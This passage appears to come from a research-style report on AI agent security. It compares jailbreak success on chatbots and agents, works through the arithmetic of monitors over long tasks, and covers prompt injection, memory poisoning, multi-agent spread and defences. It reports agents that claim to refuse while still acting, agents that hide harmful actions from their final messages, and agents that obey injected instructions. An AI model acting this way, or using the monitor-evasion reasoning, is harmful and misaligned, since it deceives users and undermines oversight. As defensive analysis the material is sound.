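Each change could plausibly weaken refusal. Models learn to treat the system prompt as the developer's instructions, so a harmful goal may seem more legitimate there. An agent that chooses one click at a time can also fail to recognize what the clicks do together. The agent software also paraphrased the user's request before passing it on, sometimes making it sound milder. When the researchers removed that step, clear refusals rose from 16 to 20.

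All the runs used one model and only ten requests. The drop from 30 to 28 could come from a single request. The two six-run drops are better evidence, but ten requests are too few to show precisely how much each part contributes.

Kumar and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Because an agent's prompt is long, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests. This made Gemini 1.5 comply more often but had little effect on the other models. Giving the chatbots a set of dummy tools also made little difference. The combination of parts therefore seems to be what matters. This fits Chiang and colleagues' finding that instructions about available actions had no effect until the user's goal was also in the system prompt.

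The coding study found a more mundane cause, which was that the software running the agent automatically told the model to continue when it refused. The model then made a plan, often recast the request as an educational example, and wrote the program. The agent had several chances to comply, while the chatbot had only one. Those extra chances may explain some of the gap, and a fairer test would also tell the chatbot to continue.

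Most of this evidence fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, which is that models gain abilities their refusal training doesn't cover. In 2024, models had been trained far more to refuse questions than to refuse to click a button. If this explains the gap, more refusal training on agent tasks should narrow it. Saha and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that told the agent to check the request and the existing files for possible harm before doing anything. Compliance fell by between 19 and 43 percentage points for four of the five models, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B.

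### What a chatbot jailbreak adds

AgentHarm provides the most direct evidence on whether chatbot jailbreaks work on agents. Andriushchenko had earlier helped develop a jailbreak template for chatbots, a fixed block of text with a space for the harmful request. The AgentHarm team changed it slightly, for example to mention tool calls instead of written answers, and tuned it mainly on one task. They then used the same template on every model, with one attempt per task.

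The benchmark gives each attempt a harm score based on how many of the task's requirements the agent met. In the forged passport task, it checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for a passport in the right name. An agent that refuses outright scores zero.

| Model | Harm score when asked directly | Harm score with the template | Refusals when asked directly | Refusals with the template |
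|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused even without a jailbreak, so adding one could make little difference. The template had no effect on the largest Llama model and made Claude 3 Haiku slightly more cautious. It removed most refusals on the other three models, even though the researchers had barely adapted it from a chatbot attack.

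Andriushchenko and colleagues also used the template on chat versions of their tasks. Although the template came from work on chatbots, it was more effective on three of the models when they acted as agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the chat tasks and 29.5% of the agent tasks, GPT-4o refused 31.8% and 9.1%, and Claude 3 Opus refused 100% and 68.2%. Claude 3 Haiku again showed the opposite pattern, refusing 72.7% in chat and 90.9% as an agent. The chat and agent tasks were similar but not identical, and the comparison did not cover self-harm, terrorism or violence.

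Adding a short instruction to the system prompt to refuse anything malicious cut GPT-4o's harm score under the jailbreak template from 72.7% to 9.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 68.7% to 29.4%, while Mistral Large 2's barely changed. The researchers hadn't tuned the template against this instruction, so an attacker who knew about it could probably write a more effective one.

The evidence for transfer is more mixed in the browser study. Kumar and colleagues tried four attacks on the tasks that each agent had refused: a fixed opening that presented the task as a safe simulation, two fixed strings from earlier research on chatbots, and rewording by people.

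| Model as a browser agent | Asked directly | With the most effective fixed text | Reworded by people | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 21% | 63% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 23% | 73% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 14% | 40% | 41% |

The paper concludes that chatbot attacks transfer effectively to browser agents. That fairly describes what people achieved by rewording requests, a skill they could have developed on chatbots. Ready-made text added much less on the more cautious models. One of the strings, generated with GCG, had also been optimised on smaller models, so it had to transfer to a new model as well as to an agent. The researchers didn't report results for the same attacks on the chat versions, so these results don't show whether the attacks were more or less effective on agents than on chatbots.

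### Robots and a search that aimed at the wrong thing

An automated attack can fail on an agent because the attack searches for the wrong kind of answer. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested three systems that used a language model to plan physical actions: a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot using GPT-4o, and a robot dog sold to the public that appeared to use GPT-3.5. They chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as colliding with a person, and tried every attack five times per action.

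| Attack | Self-driving model | Wheeled robot | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| PAIR, designed for chatbots | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR, adapted for robots | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts to attack another, did worst of the three attacks. Its judge rewards harmful text, so PAIR often found prompts that made the robot's model describe an action or tell a story about it instead of writing code. When the model did write code, it sometimes called functions that the robot didn't have. Robey and colleagues kept the same loop but gave the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and some examples of harmful actions. They also added a model to check that the robot could run the resulting code. With those changes,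 the attack succeeded every time.

The basic method transferred well once it had the right goal. The fixed template didn't have this problem because it didn't depend on a judge. Even repeating a refused request without mentioning its harmful purpose worked in at least 32 of 35 attempts on each robot. Training a robot to refuse is harder than training a chatbot, because a command to move forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous if someone is in the way, and a model can't tell which from the words alone.

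The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) argues that methods like RoboPAIR take a lot of resources to run and require significant access to the target. Robey and colleagues limited each search to ten rounds, but for the robot dog they first extracted its system prompt, then developed the attack on OpenAI's models before speaking it to the robot. The objection is partly valid for RoboPAIR, but it doesn't apply to the fixed template, which required no search.

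### What tests of newer models add

Developers have replaced almost all of these models, and tests that repeat the comparisons on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The newest model in the coding study is GPT-5.1 Codex mini, a small model from late 2025, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent. It produced harmful code for 16% of openly malicious requests and 37% of requests that described the same kinds of program without obviously malicious words. Someone who chose their words carefully could therefore still misuse a coding agent from the GPT-5 generation fairly often.

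For the leading models, most of the evidence comes from UK AISI's experts. Their jailbreak for GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent, but they needed two more days to extend their Claude Fable 5 jailbreak from single questions to some agent tasks. A jailbreak that works on a well-protected chatbot may therefore need more work before it can be used to misuse the same model as an agent.

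These results show that skilled attackers can get strong models to act harmfully as agents. They don't show that an unaltered chatbot jailbreak will do so, because the experts could revise their attacks, and there are no published success rates for the two settings. It's also unclear whether the best models still refuse less often as agents than as chatbots. Developers have had two years to train on this kind of task, so the gaps measured in 2024 could have shrunk considerably.

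### Getting through two hundred steps

An agent that has agreed to a harmful task still has to get its work past the monitors. Suppose a task takes n steps and each passes the monitor with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run passes is

P = qⁿ

A monitor that catches one harmful step in a hundred would look almost useless in a chatbot test, but it could stop most long agent runs. If a task takes 200 steps and each has a 99% chance of getting past the monitor, the whole run has only a 13% chance of getting through. At 99.9% per step, that chance rises to 82%.

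Real steps aren't independent, which can greatly change the result. An agent's jailbreak usually stays in its context throughout the task, so if the monitor misses it at the first step, it may miss it at every later step for the same reason. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every step in 1% of runs and no steps in the other 99%. Each step still has a 99% chance of passing, but 99% of runs now finish without being flagged.

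Steps also differ in how suspicious they look. An agent breaking into a network may spend most of its time listing files and reading error messages, which no monitor should block. Suppose 195 of the 200 steps look routine and always pass, while each of the other five passes 60% of the time. The average is again 99%, but the whole run now passes 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The same average per step can therefore produce almost any pass rate for the whole task.

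As with narrow jailbreaks, the result also depends on what happens after a block. The simple formula assumes that the first block ends the attempt. A product that lets the user continue is more lenient than this, and one that closes the account is harsher.

OpenAI's CyberGym test, described earlier, measured success on whole tasks. The first version of the safeguards cut the best jailbreak's success rate from 83% to 10%, so about one in eight of the tasks that the model could solve still got through. If every task took 200 steps and the steps were independent, a monitor could produce that result by blocking about 1.1% of steps. OpenAI doesn't publish the rate per step, and the real tasks vary in length. Still, a monitor can greatly reduce the number of completed tasks without blocking most steps.

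The test measured how one jailbreak performed over long tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether its search found the attack through short requests or agent tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the jailbreak transferred from chat.

Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks for the same model still worked throughout long agent tasks, so a task's length doesn't guarantee protection. The experts could see what the classifiers flagged and presumably learned to avoid the few steps most likely to trigger them, which are the steps that matter most by the arithmetic above.

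Tests on single exchanges are weak evidence of whether a chatbot jailbreak will work on an agent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers. If each harmful step in an agent's task had an independent 96% chance of getting through, an attacker would have almost no chance of completing 200 of them. Even when all 25 requests get through, the true block rate could be as high as 11%. A tester would need thousands of exchanges to tell a block rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and running complete tasks would be more informative.

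### Refusing and acting at the same time

The model itself can also stop partway through a task. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that jailbroken models often begin a harmful answer and then refuse. By then a chatbot may already have given away the dangerous part, but an agent that stops after two steps of eight may have done little damage. GPT-4o sometimes quietly did the opposite of what the user wanted instead of refusing, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it.

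Agents can also refuse in words while carrying out the task. Kumar and colleagues found runs in which an agent apologised, said it couldn't help and then carried on clicking. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a newer case, in which an agent running GPT-5.1 wrote and submitted a spam review, then ended by saying that it couldn't help with spam. That attack was a prompt injection, but a grader who read only the last message would also mistake a successful jailbreak for a refusal. The robotics survey describes a similar failure in robots, where a model refuses a command but still produces the code to carry it out.

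A monitor for agents therefore has to check tool calls as well as text, preferably before the action takes place. Another common protection is for the agent to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.98 on a test of whether it asks before making a payment. Confirmation helps against mistakes and instructions hidden in web pages, but not against jailbreaks, because the user who confirms the action is the attacker.

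### Does the agent still do good work?

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal and still produce wrong answers. This is hard to measure directly, because few researchers can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried on mathematics got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They call this loss the "jailbreak tax".

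Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice tests, most of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

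Much of the difference came from ciphers. A jailbreak that encodes the question forces the model to decode it before answering, and Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. Accuracy also tended to fall more with longer and more elaborate jailbreaks, and on questions that required more reasoning. The strongest model lost only about 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds text in front of the question to mislead the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the addition.

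Multiple-choice questions don't measure how small errors can accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will complete the task 61% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, the completion rate falls to 36%. A one-point drop in accuracy that would hardly be noticeable on a single question therefore cuts the completion rate by about 40%.

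In a preliminary experiment, the Anthropic researchers found that some of their jailbreaks reduced performance on an agent task by an average of 40%. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, so the jailbreaks were making the work harder, not just causing the model to refuse. They describe the result only as suggestive.

In other agent tests, jailbroken models lost little capability. With blocking off, OpenAI's jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym score by less than one percentage point, even though the tasks could take hundreds of tool calls. On the AgentHarm tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the jailbreak template, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, which scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks and 89.9% on the harmless versions.

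The most likely explanation for the difference is the kind of jailbreak. Having to decode instructions, and perhaps encode its work, gives an agent extra work throughout the task, while a template or a misleading prefix adds much less. OpenAI also reported only the best attack from its search, so its figure is for a jailbreak that works unusually well. The AgentHarm tasks are short and use simulated tools, so errors have little chance to build up.

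Agents used to be less dangerous partly because they often failed at the harmful tasks they attempted. In the coding study, models asked to write malicious programs from scratch produced harmful code 58% of the time on average, but only 27% of requests led to a program that ran without errors. When the models had to complete a single unfinished file, the figures were 71% and 4%. The second figure was so low largely because the agents struggled to edit the file correctly. Chiang and colleagues found something similar when they moved their web agent from imitation websites to real ones. Clear refusals fell from 16 runs in 30 to three, but the agent completed the harmful task only once, compared with ten times on the imitation sites, because it got lost in the complicated pages.

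Agents in late 2026 often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so developers can no longer count on this kind of failure. The Anthropic researchers advise against relying on capability loss when arguing that a leading model is safe. That seems right, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces the model's capability least. A safeguard that forces attackers to disguise their requests heavily may still make long tasks harder, but someone would have to measure the effect for each model.

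### The missing experiment

No published study follows the same jailbreaks from chat to long agent tasks on a leading model with all its safeguards running. To do this, researchers could collect jailbreaks that people or programs had developed entirely in chat and use them unchanged on matched requests, with the same model answering as a chatbot and acting as an agent. They would also run both without the jailbreaks for comparison. The chatbot and the agent would need the same number of chances to reverse an earlier decision to comply or refuse. For every agent run, the researchers would record whether the agent started the task, at which step it stopped and how good the finished work was. Repeating the test with the monitors' blocking turned off would separate the monitors' effect from the model's.

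AgentHarm came closest to running this experiment, but it used 2024 models, had no long tasks and reported only refusals for the chat versions. Developers are better placed to run it, and OpenAI may already have much of the data from its two-stage check of testers' jailbreaks. If OpenAI published the share of jailbreaks that got prohibited answers but failed on the longer agent tests, outsiders could see how often a jailbreak that gets answers can also get a long task done.

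## What can an attacker do to an agent that cannot be done to a chatbot?

An agent reads text that its user didn't write, may keep notes from one conversation to the next, and acts through tools. Each of these abilities allows attacks that wouldn't work on a chatbot that only answers messages. Refusal training gives little protection because it teaches a model which requests to decline, and most of these attacks use actions that are usually part of the agent's job, such as paying a bill or sharing a file.

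### Instructions in web pages, files and tool results

Suppose the bakery's agent now reads email and pays invoices. A fraudster poses as the flour supplier and emails an instruction to send future payments to a new account. If the agent obeys this prompt injection, the bakery loses the money. Refusal training doesn't cover paying suppliers, which is the agent's job. The agent would have to notice that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it.

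A language model has difficulty separating instructions from data because the developer's rules, the user's request and the fraudster's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens. A payroll program doesn't treat an employee's name as a command, because it keeps its code separate from its data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse" and traces both prompt injection and jailbreaking to it. Developers train models to give less authority to text from tools, but the model still has to judge from the text itself whether to obey.

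The attacker can also hide what happened, because people usually read an agent's final message and not its long log of tool calls. In one scenario by Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to hide the result, because they are the one reading it.

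### False entries in memory

An attacker can plant a false record in an agent's long-term memory, and unlike an ordinary jailbreak, the record remains when a new conversation starts. Many agents save records of past tasks and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker only sends queries, as any user can. The queries lead the agent to save a record that contains a false reasoning step, and the agent retrieves it later when someone asks a related question.

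At the bakery, a malicious customer might get the agent to record that the almond cake is safe for people with nut allergies. A later customer with a nut allergy could then ask about the cake and be told it is safe. Refusal training doesn't help, because the later customer asks for nothing prohibited and the false record looks like the agent's own experience. The attack works only if the attacker can write to a memory that the victim's conversations also use, and if the agent retrieves the false record when the victim asks.

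### Messages from other agents

Agents increasingly pass work to one another. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on the protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents. An attacker who owns one agent, or has taken it over with a prompt injection, can use it to send requests to other agents, and the victims are the people who rely on those agents. Such a request looks like a normal exchange between agents, and its wording alone doesn't show whether the sending agent is still working for its owner.

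OpenAI tested whether models would follow instructions on a simulated message board while doing a browsing task with no internet connection. The instructions included disclosing private information and approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in normal use.

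An attacker can also write a message that includes instructions to pass it on to other agents. Suppose each compromised agent contacts five others and 30% of them follow the instructions. Each one then compromises 1.5 others on average, so the attack spreads. If only 15% follow them, the average is 0.75 and the attack eventually stops spreading, even though every agent is still somewhat vulnerable. Researchers have built attacks that spread between agents, including Agent Smith and ARCJ, but Mia and colleagues note that these depend on particular conditions, such as agents that meet at random or a certain kind of memory.

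### Harmful tasks made of harmless tool calls

Someone who splits a harmful task into innocent questions for a chatbot has to put the answers together themselves. An agent can do that part too, and its tool calls take effect as it works. Suppose a user asks the bakery's agent to copy the customer list into the folder where it keeps the menus, and later asks it to make the folder public. Each request is reasonable by itself, but together they publish every customer's address. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, or an outsider whose injected text supplies one of the steps.

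An attack called STAC builds chains like this from working tool calls. Refusal training and monitors that check each call separately handle these chains poorly, because the harm in the last call depends on what earlier calls did.

### Unsafe steps behind a safe answer

Mia and colleagues compared nine jailbreaks by scoring only the final answers. To examine the steps before the answer, they ran three other attacks on a small agent, using harmful tasks from AgentHarm. TRACE splits up the goal, MINJA poisons the agent's memory, and AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. The researchers also tested several defences, including Self-Eval, in which the model checks its own output.

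| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe plans | Unsafe memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | Not applicable |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 35.1% | Not reported |
| MINJA | 17.3% | Not reported | 93.2% |
| MINJA with Self-Eval | 0% | Not reported | 95.7% |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | Not reported |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% | Not reported |

Self-Eval made every final answer safe but left the agent's memory and plans as bad as before. That matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a bad memory entry can affect later tasks and a tool call may cause harm before the agent writes its answer.

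The evidence on tool use is weaker. The judge labelled 75% of the agent's task-related tool interactions unsafe without an attack, 61% under AgenticRed and 68% under TRACE, so these attacks didn't make tool use worse. The test was also small. The percentages for final answers fit a set of 52 tasks, so the drop from 13.5% to 11.5% under TRACE would be a difference of one task.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the tools. A few clear cases from models this weak are enough to show that a safe answer can follow unsafe steps. This can also happen with larger models, as the spam-posting GPT-5.1 agent showed. However, the experiment can't show how often it happens with the leading models, which resist many more attacks but would also be better at carrying out an unsafe plan.

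### Two public competitions

The first of two large competitions ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on agents built with 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, each with rules to follow. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun. Participants got agents to break the rules more than 62,000 times, including at least once with every model.

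Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed to the agent directly. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. These appear to be shares of whole sessions, which would explain why they are higher than the roughly 3% of single attempts that succeeded. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but such a large gap suggests that early 2025 models resisted attacks from users much better than attacks hidden in material they read. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a much newer model.

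Dziemian and colleagues ran the other competition later that year, and most of its scenarios required attackers to make the agent take a harmful action and not mention it in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exclude attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but disclosed it, though finding out afterwards may not help much if the action is a bank transfer. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and left it out of its final message in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 left out only about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took them in about 2% of attempts.

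The participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker might lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. They didn't test attackers who could adapt over several turns.

### Scores on known attacks

OpenAI tested its models against a fixed set of known prompt injections aimed at search and other tools. It reports that the share of these attacks its models resisted rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the test because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be useful.

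On a harder test, Sol looks less secure. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions to estimate how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. The estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, though the attacks may not be the ones OpenAI used. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injections.

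A model's score on known attacks depends heavily on which models those attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have scored perfectly on a benchmark made only from those attacks, even though participants had beaten the model in 13 of 37 scenarios.

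OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an attacker it trained, to search for new attacks beyond those on fixed lists. Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. These results are better evidence than results from a fixed list, but OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

The Decoder's headline rests mainly on a browser test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the earlier formula for tests with no successful attacks, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, even to the attacks tested. Results in one setting are also weak evidence about another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success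 rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

A low failure rate also matters more when one attack can reach many agents. If Astra's failure rate of 0.21% applied to a malicious web page that 10,000 agents read, the page would redirect about 21 of them. The attacker would only have to write the page once and wouldn't need an account that the developer could close.

### What each defence guarantees

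Some defences make attacks less likely to work, while others limit the damage when they do.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Nothing about any particular attack | New attacks and repeated attempts |
| Classifiers on tool output | Nothing about attacks the classifier doesn't recognise | Encrypted instructions, or text that looks ordinary |
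| User confirmation | A person sees certain actions first, if software outside the model enforces the pause | Careless approval, and harmful actions that don't need approval |
| Limits on tools and data | The agent can't take a forbidden action through the controlled tools, even if an attack fools it completely | Badly written rules, and harmful uses of permitted actions |

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, as in the earlier Gray Swan competition. A model's resistance depended more on which company made it, probably because companies train their models differently.

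Safeguards around the model can add a lot of protection beyond what training provides. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its newer ones. With the newer safeguards, attacks on the older Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 2.0% of the time, far less often than attacks on Opus 4.5 without them. But strict defences can make an agent useless. Two of the 16 defences that Mia and colleagues tested stopped every harmful prompt in one test set but also rejected all 250 harmless ones.

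Asking the user to confirm actions works well against an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI gives its models a policy that says when to ask for approval. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, this policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests didn't measure resistance to prompt injection. Since the policy is itself an instruction to the model, a successful injection might also stop the model from asking. An approval step built into the payment software would be harder to bypass, but few people would want to approve every minor action, such as marking an email as read.

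The strongest guarantees come from limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. The Progent system uses an ordinary program to check every tool call against a list of permitted tools and inputs. Progent can tighten the rules automatically, but needs approval to loosen them. If the bakery lets its agent pay only accounts the owner has listed, the fraudster can't use an email to redirect the money, however convincing it is. The fraudster might still persuade the agent to order ten times the flour the bakery needs from the real supplier.

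Another system, CaMeL, works out the steps of a task from the user's request and doesn't let outside text change them. An invoice can supply the amount to pay, but it can't add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger. CaMeL also restricts where data from each source can go, though a chain of individually permitted transfers can still leak information. It assumes that the user's request is honest, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks. It also works badly for tasks whose steps have to come from outside text, such as when the owner tells the agent to do whatever a supplier's email asks.

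An agent's memory needs its own protection. SMSR, a system that Mia and colleagues describe, uses cryptographic codes to verify where each memory entry came from. These codes wouldn't be enough to stop MINJA, an attack in which the agent itself writes the false entry, so SMSR also leaves out random parts of the memory and combines the resulting verdicts. Its designers can prove, under their assumptions, how much this limits the influence of a few bad entries, but they tested it mostly on invented business scenarios. Protection between agents is less developed. The systems that Mia and colleagues reviewed can monitor a group of agents and raise alerts, but none provides a general way to enforce rules about who sent a message and what authority the sender has.
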